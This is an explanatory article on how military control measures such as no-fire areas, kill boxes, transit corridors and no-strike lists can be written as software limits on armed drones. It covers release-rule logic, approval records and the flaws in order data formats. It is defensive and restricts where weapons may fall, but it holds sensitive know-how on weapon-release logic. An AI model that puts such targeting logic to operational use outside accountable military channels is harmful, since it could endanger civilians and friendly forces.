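# Encoding control measures, engagement areas and no-strike lists as hard limits on uncrewed vehicles

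## Control measures, protected-target lists and machine-enforced limits

A control measure is a line, point, area or volume that a commander sets to direct or limit movement or fires (the military term for the use of weapons against a target). Armed forces also keep lists of places that nobody may attack, such as hospitals and schools, and of lawful targets that units may attack only under stated conditions. Traditionally, trained people apply these measures. A pilot studies the map before take-off, and an artillery officer checks a target against an overlay. On an uncrewed vehicle, software can do part of that work. It stores a line as coordinates and will not steer the vehicle across it, or it blocks a weapon from firing when the target lies on the wrong side. Encoding a measure as a hard limit means building software that enforces it in this way and ensuring that everything the enforcement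 depends on is correct.

### Why forces use control measures

One purpose of control measures is to prevent friendly fire. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024), identifying an aircraft by eye is difficult and risky, and the operator of a visually aimed air defence weapon usually has little time to decide whether to fire. A published route can help the operator because NATO treats adherence to published measures as a possible means of identification in itself. A navigation fault that takes a drone off its route can therefore also make it a target for friendly missiles.

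The U.S. Air Force's *Airspace Control* (2021) says coordination is most needed in large-scale combat, when crewed and uncrewed aircraft, transport flights, missiles, artillery and commercial traffic compete for the same space. Drones typically need less room than crewed aircraft. During Operation Inherent Resolve in Iraq and Syria, planners separated them from other users with kill boxes (three-dimensional areas in which forces can fire with less further coordination) and smaller subdivisions of those boxes, which let them fit significantly more users into a confined volume. The method depends on precise satellite navigation, which the Air Force says is typically the only source of position for such drones.

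Fire support measures are also meant to protect civilians. *Joint Fire Support* (2010), a US Joint Chiefs of Staff publication since replaced by a 2019 edition, lists friendly forces, populations, critical infrastructure and sites of religious or cultural significance among the things they protect.

These measures limit freedom of action. NATO accepts that constraints on friendly aircraft and air defences can make a mission less effective and let enemy aircraft through, so commanders have to decide how much risk to take and for whom. In NATO's notional risk table, commanders never accept risk to civil aviation from any military system. Artillery trajectories stay at least 2 km from crewed fixed-wing aircraft and 1 km from helicopters and uncrewed aircraft, though commanders may shorten the distance for small uncrewed aircraft.

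### Who sets them, and the two orders that publish them

In a joint force, which combines several services, the joint force commander is responsible for the airspace and normally appoints an airspace control authority to run it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Airspace Control* (2014) explains that the officer appointed usually also commands the air component and the air defence of the area, because the three functions are closely linked. The authority writes a standing airspace control plan, which the joint force commander approves. Subordinate commanders then request measures such as a corridor for helicopters or an orbit for a tanker aircraft. A coordination centre merges the requests and resolves conflicts, and the joint force commander decides any that remain. Under NATO doctrine, the airspace control authority cannot veto another commander's operation.

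Land commanders set most of the measures that govern fires on the ground, and the level of command required depends on the measure. Under the 2010 edition of US fire support doctrine, a unit of any size may establish a no-fire area, but a division or higher command usually establishes a free-fire area. The same area can therefore contain measures set by several headquarters, each with the authority to change its own.

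The people who fly receive much of this information through two orders. The air tasking order assigns the missions, specifying which aircraft fly, for what purpose and when. The airspace control order lists the airspace measures in force and their times of activation. It is normally published daily, and the U.S. Air Force describes it as effective for the same 24-hour period as the air tasking order, with changes in between as operations require. A drone's mission in the air tasking order makes sense only with the airspace control order, which shows the corridors and closed volumes along the way. Both orders already exist in machine-readable form. ALSSA, an American multi-service doctrine centre, traces the formatted data now behind them to a planning system from 2001.

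The airspace control order contains only some of a vehicle's limits. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let the airspace control plan determine which fire support measures go into the order. Units also receive such measures by message, database update or map overlay, through command and fire support channels. Intelligence staff maintain the no-strike list separately. A drone with a complete and current airspace control order may still lack a no-fire area that a battalion drew that morning.

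### The families of measures

NATO sorts its measures into seven categories, of which air reference points, air defence zones, maritime measures and civil-style air traffic control measures play only a small part here. The following matter most for an armed uncrewed vehicle.

| Family | Function | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace coordinating measures | Organise who may use a volume of airspace, when and how | Transit corridor, restricted operating zone |
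| Permissive fire support coordination measures | Ease fires into an area | Free-fire area, kill box |
| Restrictive fire support coordination measures | Limit fires into an area or across a line | No-fire area, restrictive fire line |
| Manoeuvre boundaries | Give one unit responsibility for a piece of ground | Boundary between two brigades |
| No-strike list | Names protected entities that nobody may attack while they keep that status | Hospital, school |
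| Restricted target list | Names lawful military targets that units may attack only within stated limits or with special approval | Chemical weapons store |

A permissive measure removes some of the coordination a commander would otherwise have to complete before firing, but the law of war and the rules of engagement still apply. The 2019 American doctrine, *JP 3-09*, explicitly warns that a coordinated fire line, beyond which ground forces may fire without further coordination, does not authorise indiscriminate fire. Different forces can also classify the same line differently. The fire support coordination line is permissive for the area beyond it, but the air component also regards it as restrictive for the area short of it, where pilots need to coordinate with the land commander.

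The two lists differ in law as well as in strictness. Entries on the no-strike list are protected by law or placed off limits by policy, while a restricted target is a military target with conditions attached. In 2010 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave weapons of mass destruction as a typical case, because a conventional bomb might do little damage around the site but the chemical or radiological material it released could do a great deal.

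A list entry also does not set a boundary, since it can identify a clinic without specifying how far away a bomb must fall. *JP 3-09* therefore requires the staff element that coordinates joint fires to review both lists and build suitable fire support measures for all fire plans, and names incidental death or injury to civilians as a possible result of failing to do so. The same problem arises in software, because a name on a list does not define an area on the ground.

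### When software applies the measure

Commanders draw these measures for people to read. American doctrine recommends, for example, that a fire support coordination line follow well-defined terrain where possible, so that aircrews can recognise it from the air. A pilot who can see the river that forms the line may stay on the right side of it even when the order contains a wrong coordinate. If a clerk has swapped two digits, software that has only the coordinates will enforce the wrong line every time.

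A crew also knows what the measure is for and can ask by radio when an order looks odd. Doctrine relies on such judgment, and both Joint Chiefs publications open with the instruction to follow the guidance except when, in the commander's judgment, exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise. Software designers have to decide in advance much that a crew would decide on the spot, including whether the limit covers the aircraft alone or also the effects of its weapons, which exceptions exist, who may invoke them, and what happens where two measures overlap.

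Software has the advantage of consistency. It can repeat a check many times a second, and the check is the same in the twentieth hour as in the first. This matters most on long flights, when human attention flags. But NATO points out that a large drone's mission can span several air tasking orders, so the limits that the ground crew loaded before take-off may no longer be in force.

### A fictional case

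The running example is an invented mission in which a fixed-wing armed drone flies at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) over an engagement area of 10 by 6 km. "Engagement area" here means the area outside which the drone may not use force. In land doctrine the term means an area where a commander plans to concentrate fires, so a programmer who took it from an army order could easily encode the wrong meaning.

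Three smaller features lie inside the engagement area. There is a clinic compound of 100 by 60 m, which is on the no-strike list. A friendly battalion has drawn a no-fire area over ground where its patrols are working. And a transit corridor crosses the area, through which helicopters pass at certain hours. (NATO would place a transit corridor in the rear and call its temporary counterpart near the front a transit route; the example uses one name for both.)

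At 40 m/s, the drone crosses the engagement area in 250 seconds along its long side and 150 seconds along its short side. It flies the length of the clinic compound in 2.5 seconds. The compound covers 6,000 of the engagement area's 60 million square metres, or one ten-thousandth. On a screen that shows the engagement area 1,000 pixels wide, the compound measures 10 by 6 pixels.

### Four strengths of enforcement

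The weakest form of enforcement is display. The operator's screen shows the outline of a protected site, such as a clinic, and protection depends on the operator noticing it in time. A warning adds an alarm when the drone's course or aim point would break the limit. The operator can still carry on, and operators who hear many needless alarms tend to start ignoring them.

A block that a person can lift goes further, because the software stops the action until someone with the right authority releases it. This suits the no-fire area well, because the headquarters that set it may approve fires there mission by mission. A good implementation would identify who gave the approval, limit the approval to a place and a time, and record it.

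The strongest form is a block that nobody can lift during the mission. An authorised person can change it before take-off, but once the drone is flying, neither the operator nor the commander can. An intruder who has taken over the control link can't lift it either, at least through the ordinary command path. This makes the block attractive for protecting the clinic, but it is stricter than the doctrine, under which a no-strike entity can lose its protected status. A force that chooses it cannot act on such a loss until the drone has landed. Errors in the block also can't be corrected during flight. If the stored outline lies 300 m from the real compound, this limit covers an empty field instead of the patients.

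How strictly a limit binds an uncrewed aircraft also changes when communications fail. After losing its datalink, the aircraft follows a programmed profile, which may have it loiter, divert or return to base. Displays and warnings no longer affect what it does, because nobody who sees them can act, and an operator can no longer lift a block that normally yields to their permission. Designers therefore have to work out separately how each of these two kinds of limit should operate during the minutes or hours without contact.

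### Hard and soft constraints

The four strengths concern what people can do about a limit. Limits also differ in whether the software can trade them off against the mission. A hard constraint is a condition that every permitted action must satisfy, whatever the mission would gain by breaking it. A soft constraint penalizes a breach, but a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty.

A route planner for lorries uses both hard limits and trade-offs. A lorry 4.2 m high cannot pass under a bridge with 4.0 m of clearance, so the planner discards every route under that bridge, however much time it would save. A toll only adds to the cost of a route, so the planner uses a toll road when the time saved is worth the money.

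Let J(a) be the planner's score for an action a, where lower is better, and let d(a) be the distance by which the action intrudes into a forbidden area, or 0 if it stays out. A planner with a hard constraint minimises J(a) over only those actions for which d(a) = 0. With a soft constraint and a penalty weight w, it minimises J(a) + w × d(a) over all actions. If w is 100 points per metre, cutting 20 m into the no-fire area adds 2,000 points, and the planner takes the short cut if it lowers J(a) by 2,500. A higher weight makes such trades rarer, but it rules them out only if the designers can show that no reduction in J(a) the planner could compute will exceed the penalty.

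Hard constraints can also leave a vehicle with no permitted route. If both roads out of a village run under low bridges, a lorry too tall for them must wait. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers must make sure it always has a permitted action.

Software needs to enforce both kinds of block with a hard constraint. When an authorised person lifts a block, the software removes that constraint for a stated place and time, but it does not start weighing the clinic against the value of the target. Exceptions can also be hard conditions that software enforces exactly, such as a rule that allows no fires in an area without a recorded approval from the headquarters that set the area.

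### From order to enforced limit

For the drone in the example, the path from a commander's decision to a working limit has these steps:

1. A commander sets the measure, or intelligence staff enter the clinic on the list, and the staff publish it.
2. Staff or software turn the entry into data: shape, heights, times and responsible authority.
3. A second person checks the data against the order and resolves conflicts with other measures.
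4. Engineers add margins for position error, the drone's turning distance and the effects of its weapons.
5. The ground crew load the limits and confirm which version is on board.
6. In flight, the software tests every manoeuvre and weapon release against the limits and blocks any that would break one.
7. The staff send changes, and the drone confirms each one or follows a rule fixed in advance for lost contact.

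## What each measure forbids, permits or makes conditional

A measure's doctrinal definition is often a single sentence that leaves much unstated. Before software can enforce the measure, someone has to write it as a rule with five parts: whom it binds, what it governs (movement, fires or the effects of fires), the default answer, the exceptions, and who may lift it.

*JP 3-52*, the American joint doctrine on airspace control, defines a no-fire area as an area into which a commander prohibits fires or their effects. The rule applies to anyone who fires, whatever the weapon. It does not restrict movement, so the drone in the example may fly over the battalion's no-fire area. It may also release a weapon from there at a target outside, provided that no effects reach the inside. Storing the area as a keep-out geofence would force the drone to make needless detours and would not stop it from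 firing into the area from outside.

A no-fire area prohibits fires by default. Its one-sentence definition contains no exceptions, but the planning notes beside it list two. *JP3-52 Joint Airspace Control Codes*, a published list of machine-readable codes for these measures, repeats the definition without the notes. It also describes the restrictive fire line as a ban on fires across it, without mentioning that *JP 3-09* allows them if the affected force agrees. Software built from the code list alone would therefore treat both conditional rules as absolute.

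The word "fires" needs a definition too. In 2010 the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined fires as the use of weapon systems to create a lethal or nonlethal effect on a target. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Fires and Effects* (2024) counts as fires any means used to delay, disrupt, degrade or destroy enemy capabilities. Under the Marine definition, a drone that jams enemy radios inside a no-fire area delivers fires into it. Under the 2010 definition, that depends on whether the jammer counts as a weapon system, so whoever encodes the measure has to ask whether it does.

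### Nine measures as rules

The table applies the five parts to nine measures. The doctrinal entries follow the 2019 edition of *JP 3-09*, with details from *JP 3-52*, and "engagement area" means the same as in the example. "No objection" means only that the measure does not stop the action, though other checks still can.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it governs | Default | Exceptions | Who may lift it |
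|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-fire area | Anyone who fires | Fires and effects into the area | Block | Approval for a single mission; immediate defence of a force under attack from inside | The headquarters that set it; in defence, the commander under attack |
| Restrictive fire area | Anyone who fires | Fires and effects that exceed the stated restrictions | Block above the restrictions | Coordination | The headquarters that set it |
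| Restrictive fire line | Converging friendly forces and units firing for them | Fires and effects across the line | Block | Coordination | The affected force |
| Free-fire area | Anyone who fires | Fires into the area | No objection | None needed | No approval needed |
| Fire support coordination line | Anyone who attacks surface targets | Fires on either side; effects on or behind the line | Coordinate first | Exceptional circumstances, beyond the line only | Beyond it, affected commanders; short of it, the land or amphibious commander |
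| Kill box | Participants and non-participants, differently | Attacks on surface targets inside; entry by others | Participants: no objection; others: stay out | Restrictions set for that box | The commander who set it |
| Restricted operations zone | Aircraft without authorisation | Entry | Block | Authorisation before entry | The organisation that owns the zone |
| Coordinating altitude | All airspace users | Crossing by aircraft or fires | Coordinate first | None stated | The airspace control elements affected |
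| Engagement area | This drone | Use of force outside the area | Outside: block; inside: no objection | None unless the order states one | The command that set it |

*JP 3-09* lists jettisoning aircraft munitions as one purpose of a free-fire area. A drone with a failing engine may need to drop its weapons to stay airborne. The software should treat that as a weapon release and direct the drone to a free-fire area if one is within reach.

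### Restrictions outside the shape

The map symbol for a restrictive fire area may show the restrictions themselves or only refer to an operation order. In the second case, software that imports the shape without the order will lack the restrictions. A developer can turn a ban on weapons above a certain size into a test on weapon type. An instruction to avoid damaging an irrigation system does not specify such a test, so until a person has defined one, it is safest to treat the whole area as a no-fire area. Staff can also agree the location, dimensions and restrictions of an "on-call" area in advance and activate it later, so the data must record whether each area is in force.

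A restrictive fire line runs between converging friendly forces. The commander of both forces sets the line, but the affected force must agree to any fires across it. If a drone supports the force east of the line, for example, it needs the western force's agreement to strike west of the line. The rule therefore needs separate entries for who set the line and who may approve fires across it, and the approver depends on which side of the line the weapon lands on.

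### A coordination line is not a wall

The duties at a fire support coordination line depend on who is firing. The air component has to coordinate its fires short of the line. Under *JP 3-09*, the land and maritime components have to coordinate with affected commanders when they fire beyond it. Two identical drones over the same field can therefore be subject to different rules if one belongs to a division and the other to the air component. If a drone passes from one component to the other in flight, its rule has to change too.

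A hard software limit at the line would wrongly stop the drone from flying across, even though the line does not regulate flight, and would block strikes that the right commanders had already cleared. It would also be wrong to treat everything beyond the line as open to attack. According to *JP 3-09*, the line is not a boundary and does not create a free-fire area on its far side, where special operations troops, for example, may be operating.

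The amount of coordination required is less clear. The definition in *JP 3-52* calls for coordination before any engagement, on either side of the line. Under the planning notes, forces attacking beyond it should *inform* affected commanders early enough for them to react. Informing takes one message, but coordinating normally takes a reply too. Software can check for either, but someone has to decide which is required.

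Under the same notes, an inability to coordinate does not rule out an attack beyond the line in exceptional circumstances, although it raises the risk of friendly fire. Automating this clause is dangerous because a drone that has lost its datalink cannot coordinate, and a literal encoding would then give it the most freedom when nobody could correct it. A safer design lets only a person in contact with the drone declare the circumstances exceptional.

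One part of the rule resembles a hard limit, but it applies to weapon effects and not to the aircraft. *JP 3-52* states that supporting forces attacking beyond the line "must ensure" that no effects fall on or behind it, whereas *JP 3-09* uses only "should not". A developer who wants to encode this as a hard limit has to follow the *JP 3-52* wording.

### What a kill box removes

A kill box removes the need for further coordination with the commander who set it and for terminal attack control, in which a qualified controller directs the attacking aircraft and clears it to release weapons. *JP 3-09* calls the kill box "a measure, not a mission" because it does not order anyone to attack. Aircraft and ground forces that are not taking part have to stay out of the kill box.

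Besides complying with the law of war and the rules of engagement, forces still have to identify the target, confirm its location and know where friendly troops are. *JP 3-09* keeps the identification and validation steps even when a target appears at short notice and leaves only minutes for a decision. The law also requires that expected harm to civilians not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. In 2010 the Joint Chiefs of Staff described collateral damage estimation as an important step in developing a target.

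The logic can be written in one line. Let I mean that the target is positively identified, R that the attack complies with the law and the rules of engagement, and C that the collateral damage estimate is acceptable. Let A mean that the required coordination and terminal control are in place, and K that the target is inside an active kill box in which this drone participates. Then:

release allowed = I and R and C and (A or K)

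K can replace only A, so the correct formula is "I and R and C and (K or A)". Suppose a programmer writes "K or (I and R and C and A)" instead. If an unidentified lorry drives into the kill box, K is true and I is false, so the faulty formula allows a release that the correct one would block. The remaining checks matter more inside the kill box than outside, because there is no controller who might notice that the lorry is carrying civilians.

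The term "kill box" has also changed meaning. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) recounts that kill boxes in the 1991 Gulf War were grid squares, about 30 nautical miles long, used mainly to keep aircraft apart. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US air planners called every square in the operations area a kill box, even where nobody planned to attack, so a controller could send an aircraft to a kill box to refuel. A 2005 manual made the kill box a fire support measure and moved map references to a separate grid. Software that still called every grid square a kill box would treat a map reference as permission to fire.

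Colours cause a similar problem. In the 2005 manual, a blue kill box allowed attacks from the air only, while a purple one allowed them together with artillery and other indirect fires, usually under altitude limits. Neuenswander and colleagues report that US forces in Korea instead used colours for altitude layers. The manual that followed, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, so developers who cannot obtain it should not assume that the colours of 2008 still apply.

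### Zones and altitudes

A restricted operations zone reserves airspace for a particular activity, and aircraft need authorisation from the organisation that owns the zone before they enter. *JP 3-52* lists refuelling areas, parachute drop zones and areas for uncrewed aircraft among its uses. A drone assigned to an uncrewed aircraft area should stay inside it, while a passing helicopter should avoid it. The data therefore has to name the authorised users as well as the zone's outline and type. Such an area generally covers where the drone operates but not its route there, so other measures have to govern the transit.

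The coordinating altitude separates airspace users by height and marks where responsibility passes from one airspace control element to another. A drone may climb through it after coordinating with the affected elements. Firing through that altitude, including dropping a weapon from above it, requires the same coordination.

The meaning of "coordinating altitude" also depends on the date of the doctrine. In 2010 the Joint Chiefs of Staff used the term for a height that separated fixed-wing aircraft from helicopters. Later doctrine gives that function to the "coordination level", below which fixed-wing aircraft normally do not fly. In *JP3-52 Joint Airspace Control Codes*, the entry for each term refers to the other. A fixed-wing drone could therefore receive a coordinating altitude meant for handover and treat it as a minimum flying height. The airspace control plan or order also specifies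 whether a coordination level is advisory or mandatory, which could determine whether software issues a warning or imposes a block.

The code list has no entry for engagement areas. A search for "engagement" finds only air defence zones, where fighters or missiles engage threats in the air. The limit on where a drone may use force therefore needs its own definition.

### Approvals as data

Several of these rules forbid an action unless it has been coordinated. Two headquarters can coordinate by telephone, but the drone's software cannot check a call. It needs a record it can verify, with at least an issuer, a scope and an expiry time.

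The record's issuer must have the authority to lift that particular measure. A battalion can approve fires into its own no-fire area but cannot waive restrictions that a division has set next to that area. A digital signature lets the drone confirm who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. The record's scope specifies the measure, the drone, the place and the weapon. Doctrine provides for single-mission approval in no-fire areas, and such an approval should not carry over to the next flight. The record should also state whether it grants approval or only confirms receipt of a notice.

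Suppose the battalion approves one weapon of a given type against a point in its no-fire area, with an allowance of 50 m, from 14:10 to 14:25. If the drone releases the weapon at 14:24:50 and it takes 25 seconds to fall, it will land at 14:25:15, when a patrol may already be moving back in. The software should therefore compare the expiry time with the expected impact time. It should also treat a missing or damaged record as no approval.

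A valid record proves who approved the strike, but not that the decision was sound. If an officer signs for the wrong coordinates, the drone will still accept them.

### Self-defence in a no-fire area

Approval by the headquarters that set the area fits this kind of record well, but the self-defence exception is harder to fit. Under *JP 3-09*, the exception applies when an enemy force inside the area engages a friendly force and the commander under attack determines that immediate protection is necessary. The response must be the minimum needed to defend the force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff used the same wording in 2010.

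Software can test some of this. Sensors may be able to locate the source of the shots, and a program can then easily check whether it lies inside the area. Establishing that the shooters are enemies is harder, because the battalion drew the area around its own patrols. Whether the troops need protection is a judgement that doctrine assigns to the commander whose troops are under fire, not to the drone or its operator. Minimum force depends on alternatives that the drone may have no data on, such as whether the patrol could withdraw behind smoke. A program could produce an answer to all these questions, but the exception requires the engaged commander to make the determination.

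The wording also leaves unclear whether a drone that comes under fire itself counts as a friendly force. Because nobody is on board, there is a good case for having it leave the area rather than return fire, even if it might be lost.

Designers can leave out the self-defence exception. This makes the software simpler to build and test, and an enemy cannot stage an attack to provoke the drone into a strike among the patrols. But a patrol pinned down by fire from a house inside the no-fire area has to wait for the headquarters' approval or for another weapon whose crew can use the exception. Commanders who know this may draw smaller no-fire areas, or none, and lose some of the protection against mistaken strikes.

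They can also let only a person invoke the exception. The commander under attack requests the strike, and the software lifts the block at a stated place for a few minutes. This is closer to the doctrine, but it takes time and is unavailable if the link fails. Suppose the request takes 60 seconds to reach the drone. A drone 4 km away needs 100 seconds to arrive anyway, so the request does not delay the strike. If the drone is already overhead, the patrol spends another minute under fire. A patrol leader with only a voice radio must rely on the operator to enter the request, which adds a chance of error.

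For the battalion's area, it seems better to let only a person invoke the exception. The drone already needs a way to receive approvals from the headquarters, and the troops requesting the strike are among those a mistake would endanger. The argument is weaker for a no-fire area that protects a village, because the residents would bear much of the risk though they had no part in the request.

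## Representing airspace and fire support measures as data

A drone can enforce a measure only if the measure is encoded as a record that software can read. The record needs a type and an identifier that later messages can use to refer to the same measure. It needs a shape with a map datum, lower and upper heights marked as above ground or sea level, and start and end times with a time zone. It also needs an issuer, a version number and the rule, including its exceptions and who may lift it.

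The transit corridor in the fictional case uses all of these fields. The values below are invented. Positions are in metres east and north of the engagement area's south-west corner, and the ground is 600 m above sea level.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Corridor H7 |
| Type and usage | Corridor or route (CORRTE); transit route (TR) |
| Shape | Centreline from (4,000, 0) to (4,000, 6,000); total width 1,000 m |
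| Position reference | Local grid on WGS 84, the datum that GPS uses |
| Heights | 150 to 450 m above ground |
| Active | 12 May, 06:00 to 07:30 and 18:00 to 19:30 UTC |
| Issuer | Airspace control authority |
| Version | 3; replaces version 2 |
| Rule for movement | While active, block entry without authorisation from the controlling agency |
| Rule for fires | While active, block any weapon path through the corridor without the same authorisation |

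If the record gave a width of 1,000 m without the word "total", a programmer could apply it to each side of the centreline and double the corridor's width. At 40 m/s, the drone would then take 50 seconds to cross the corridor instead of 25.

### The message format and its codes

American forces exchange orders in the United States Message Text Format (USMTF), a set of structured text messages that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) maintains and revises as doctrine changes. NATO has its own message catalogue, APP-11, and formatting system, ADatP-03.

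The Army Study Guide, a website for soldiers, reproduces a US Army format for the airspace control order. One line establishes or cancels a measure, and the next gives a serial number. Other lines give the type of outline, the coordinates, the width or radius, the lower and upper altitudes, and the call sign and frequencies of the controlling agency. The lines for shape and height have no place for the map datum.

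The format accepts six-digit grid references, which each identify a square 100 m across and are therefore coarse for a small site. Suppose a clerk draws a no-fire area tightly around the clinic compound, whose southern and northern edges lie at 56,710 and 56,770 m on the grid. Both numbers shorten to 567, so the outline in the order becomes a line, and no point lies inside it.

These lines also contain no rule, so the receiving system has to derive it from the kind of measure, which is identified by codes. *JP3-52 Joint Airspace Control Codes* contains 8 type codes and 109 usage codes. Types are broad, such as corridor or route, restricted operations zone and reference point, while usages are more specific, such as air-to-air refuelling area or drop zone. The list does not pair usages with types, so a developer needs another document to see which combinations make sense.

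The National Information Exchange Model (NIEM), an American set of shared data definitions, lists the eight types in *jp3-52:AirspaceCoordinatingMeasureTypeCodeSimpleType*. This is a schema, a file that programs can use to check incoming data. A program that uses it will reject any type outside the eight, but will accept a corridor miscoded as a reference point because both codes are valid.

The code list and the message format also differ in places. The list's code for an area reserved for uncrewed aircraft is "UA", but its note gives "UAV" as the USMTF term. Software that searches an order only for "UA" could therefore miss the area meant for the drone. "JSOA", the abbreviation for a joint special operations area, is not a recognised USMTF term, and the list's instruction is to enter "SOF" instead. The code for a force air coordination area has no description.

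Conversion also corrupted some of the text. The definition of a forward refuelling point begins "A temporary facility degrees organized", apparently because a program turned a dash into a degree sign and then into a word. A reader can ignore this error in a definition, but similar damage to a coordinate could move a boundary.

### What an airspace measure protects

Even specialists have misread what the codes stand for. Roberts, Shafer and Pope (2022), in *Coordination Measures*, describe a review that began around 2010. One of them had taught at the Air Force's training unit for air operations centres, and the other two had been chiefs of combat operations. They had assumed that an airspace measure kept other aircraft, artillery shells and rockets away from an aircraft circling inside it, unless whoever was flying or firing them had coordinated first. They write that they were wrong. Friendly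 artillery crews could have followed the rules and still put a drone in a restricted operations zone at risk.

The same review found more than 160 usages, drawn from joint and NATO doctrine and from a proposed airspace planning tool. USMTF and *JP 3-52* both misclassified fire support measures from *JP 3-09* as airspace usages. This matters to a programmer because software that treats everything labelled "airspace" as a place to avoid would wrongly turn a no-fire area into a keep-out geofence.

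A working group of specialists in fires, airspace and command systems met with coalition partners in June 2010. By December its successors had reduced 168 usages to 97 and sorted them into seven categories, with separate categories for airspace measures and fire support measures. They also chose five airspace measures that every airspace and fires system should recognise: the restricted operating zone, the air corridor, the coordinating altitude, the no-fly area and the high-density airspace control zone. Under the new concept, an airspace measure would keep out both aircraft and fires until the user had coordinated. Corridor H7 follows this concept, so its record has one rule for movement and another for fires.

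The published code list does not reflect the separation. Its 109 usages still include the no-fire area, the free-fire area, the fire support coordination line and the kill box, all under the heading of airspace coordinating measures. A developer who imports the list therefore needs a separate table linking each code to a rule, and someone who knows the current doctrine should check that table line by line.

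### The kill box code that never reached the order

A correct code is useless if the system that writes the orders cannot send it. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) describes this problem with the kill box. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, kill boxes did not appear on the airspace control order. When the 2005 manual redefined them, its writers assumed that the command systems would adopt the change.

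In 2005, DISA's change board changed an outdated code, KILLB, to KILLBX for the 2006 version of USMTF. The safe limit was six characters, so "kill box" would not fit in full. DISA could not require anyone to adopt the new version, and the Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS), the Air Force software that produced the air tasking order and the airspace control order, never adopted it.

In 2007 the Air Force decided to replace TBMCS and moved it to maintenance funding, which was not enough to upgrade it beyond USMTF 2004, a version that reflected the doctrine of 2003. For more than 17 years, the two orders could contain only the terms and codes that DISA had written for that doctrine. An instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff required the services to use the latest version, but they gave the work low priority. Units that needed to publish newer measures invented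 local workarounds.

The freeze had one advantage: orders stayed readable across the force, even as other software changed faster and faster, because every system had to handle the same old version. For a drone builder, the version in use matters more than the latest one. A parser that supports only the newest USMTF may fail on the orders headquarters send, and a parser for the old version still has to handle each local workaround.

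The 2009 edition of the kill box manual, which followed a joint test completed in 2007, tied kill boxes to a worldwide grid and added a kill box coordinator. Later editions came out without any test on fielded systems. Fillman and DeFore call the instructions in the 2014 and 2018 editions "doctrinally correct, but tactically incorrect" because many of them could not work in units' digital systems.

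Nobody recognised the problem until 2020, when the Army and Air Force doctrine centres asked for a detailed review. They wanted the manual to specify which kind of restricted operations zone should represent the airspace part of a kill box, because the choice affected how artillery systems reacted. The review found that planners could not select KILLBX in orders produced by TBMCS.

The test that followed in December 2021 covered 16 systems and components from all the services, including the Army's airspace system and AFATDS, the software that artillery units use to plan and direct fires. The testers developed a way to build a kill box from data that a USMTF 2004 order could carry, and checked that the systems could transmit and process it. They also confirmed that AFATDS responded correctly to each portion of the kill box. Fillman and DeFore describe the solution as the best set of trade-offs,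 but its exact construction is not public.

The test also confirmed that staff at every level still had to track the status of kill boxes by hand, for both fires and airspace. A drone can therefore use the order to locate a kill box, but not to determine whether it is active now. In the release rule given earlier, K is true only when the target is inside an *active* kill box. Software that sets K to true for every kill box on the order would waive coordination and terminal control before staff had opened the box or after they had closed it. A safer default is to treat each kill box as closed until a person confirms that it is open.

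### What has replaced the old system

KRADOS, a suite of planning applications, has gradually been replacing TBMCS. The air operations centre in Qatar switched to KRADOS on 20 November 2022, when it built and flew both orders without TBMCS for the first time, according to Kessel Run's *AFCENT’s 609th CAOC shifts to user-focused software suite*. Kessel Run, the Air Force software unit that developed KRADOS, had also maintained TBMCS since 2017.

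Other centres have taken longer. DOT&E's *Air Operations Center*, a review of fiscal year 2024 by the Pentagon's operational test office, describes the older Increment 10.1 as still the main software in the field. The Air Force was delivering the newer Block 20 software, which includes KRADOS, piece by piece. It had not run a dedicated operational test of any Block 20 version, and DOT&E had not approved a test strategy for Block 20. In February 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center* still gave 10.1 as the fielded version and reported that KRADOS had started to reach the Air Force's 21 centres.

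Neither Kessel Run's announcement nor DOT&E's review mentions the KILLBX code or whether KRADOS can update the status of a kill box. Users praised the new suite's flexibility, but that is weak evidence about whether a specific message field works. Several editions of the kill box manual relied on such a field working.

In spring 2026, Kessel Run began DUNE, a project to create a common data layer, according to Newsinfo.ru's *ВВС США свяжут старое оборудование центров управления операциями с облаком*, which draws on an American magazine interview. DUNE uses a data description language, a single format in which old on-site equipment and new cloud applications describe and exchange their data. The head of Kessel Run said that without it, each operations centre would remain a closed system that engineers must adapt separately.

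The Air Force is also planning a next-generation centre that it wants to use data fusion and artificial intelligence. In February, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the draft request to industry was due in August 2026, the final request in November and a contract in June 2027. Defense Daily's *Air Force Mulls Draft Solicitation On Future Air Operations Center Weapon System* later gave September and January as the dates for the two requests. A drone that enters service before then will probably have to read orders from both old and new systems.

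### How civil aviation describes a zone

Civil authorities publish restricted airspace to thousands of operators who have no shared headquarters to ask, so their formats state more explicitly. Some of these formats are still text. For example, the FAA, the American civil aviation regulator, requires notices of airspace reservations to follow a fixed order, beginning with an exclamation mark, the responsible office and the location.

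The Aeronautical Information Exchange Model (AIXM), a structured format for aeronautical data, is more detailed. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, publishes guidance on encoding airspace in AIXM. In the guidance's sample, each airspace has a type, a designator, a period of validity, a sequence number and a correction number. The height limits have both a unit and a reference, and the outline includes its coordinate system. These fields would suit a zone that drones must avoid, and several have no equivalent in the Army lines for shape and height. As in the military message, though, the airspace's type and class mostly determine the rule for entering it.

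AIXM can also build one shape from others, starting with a base and then adding, subtracting or intersecting further volumes in a numbered sequence. EUROCONTROL warns that the order can change the result. Let E be the drone's engagement area, C the zone around the clinic that must be left out, and X an extension that the commander adds later, which overlaps C. If the software calculates (E − C) ∪ X, it removes the clinic zone and then puts part of it back. Calculating (E ∪ X) − C instead keeps the whole clinic zone out.

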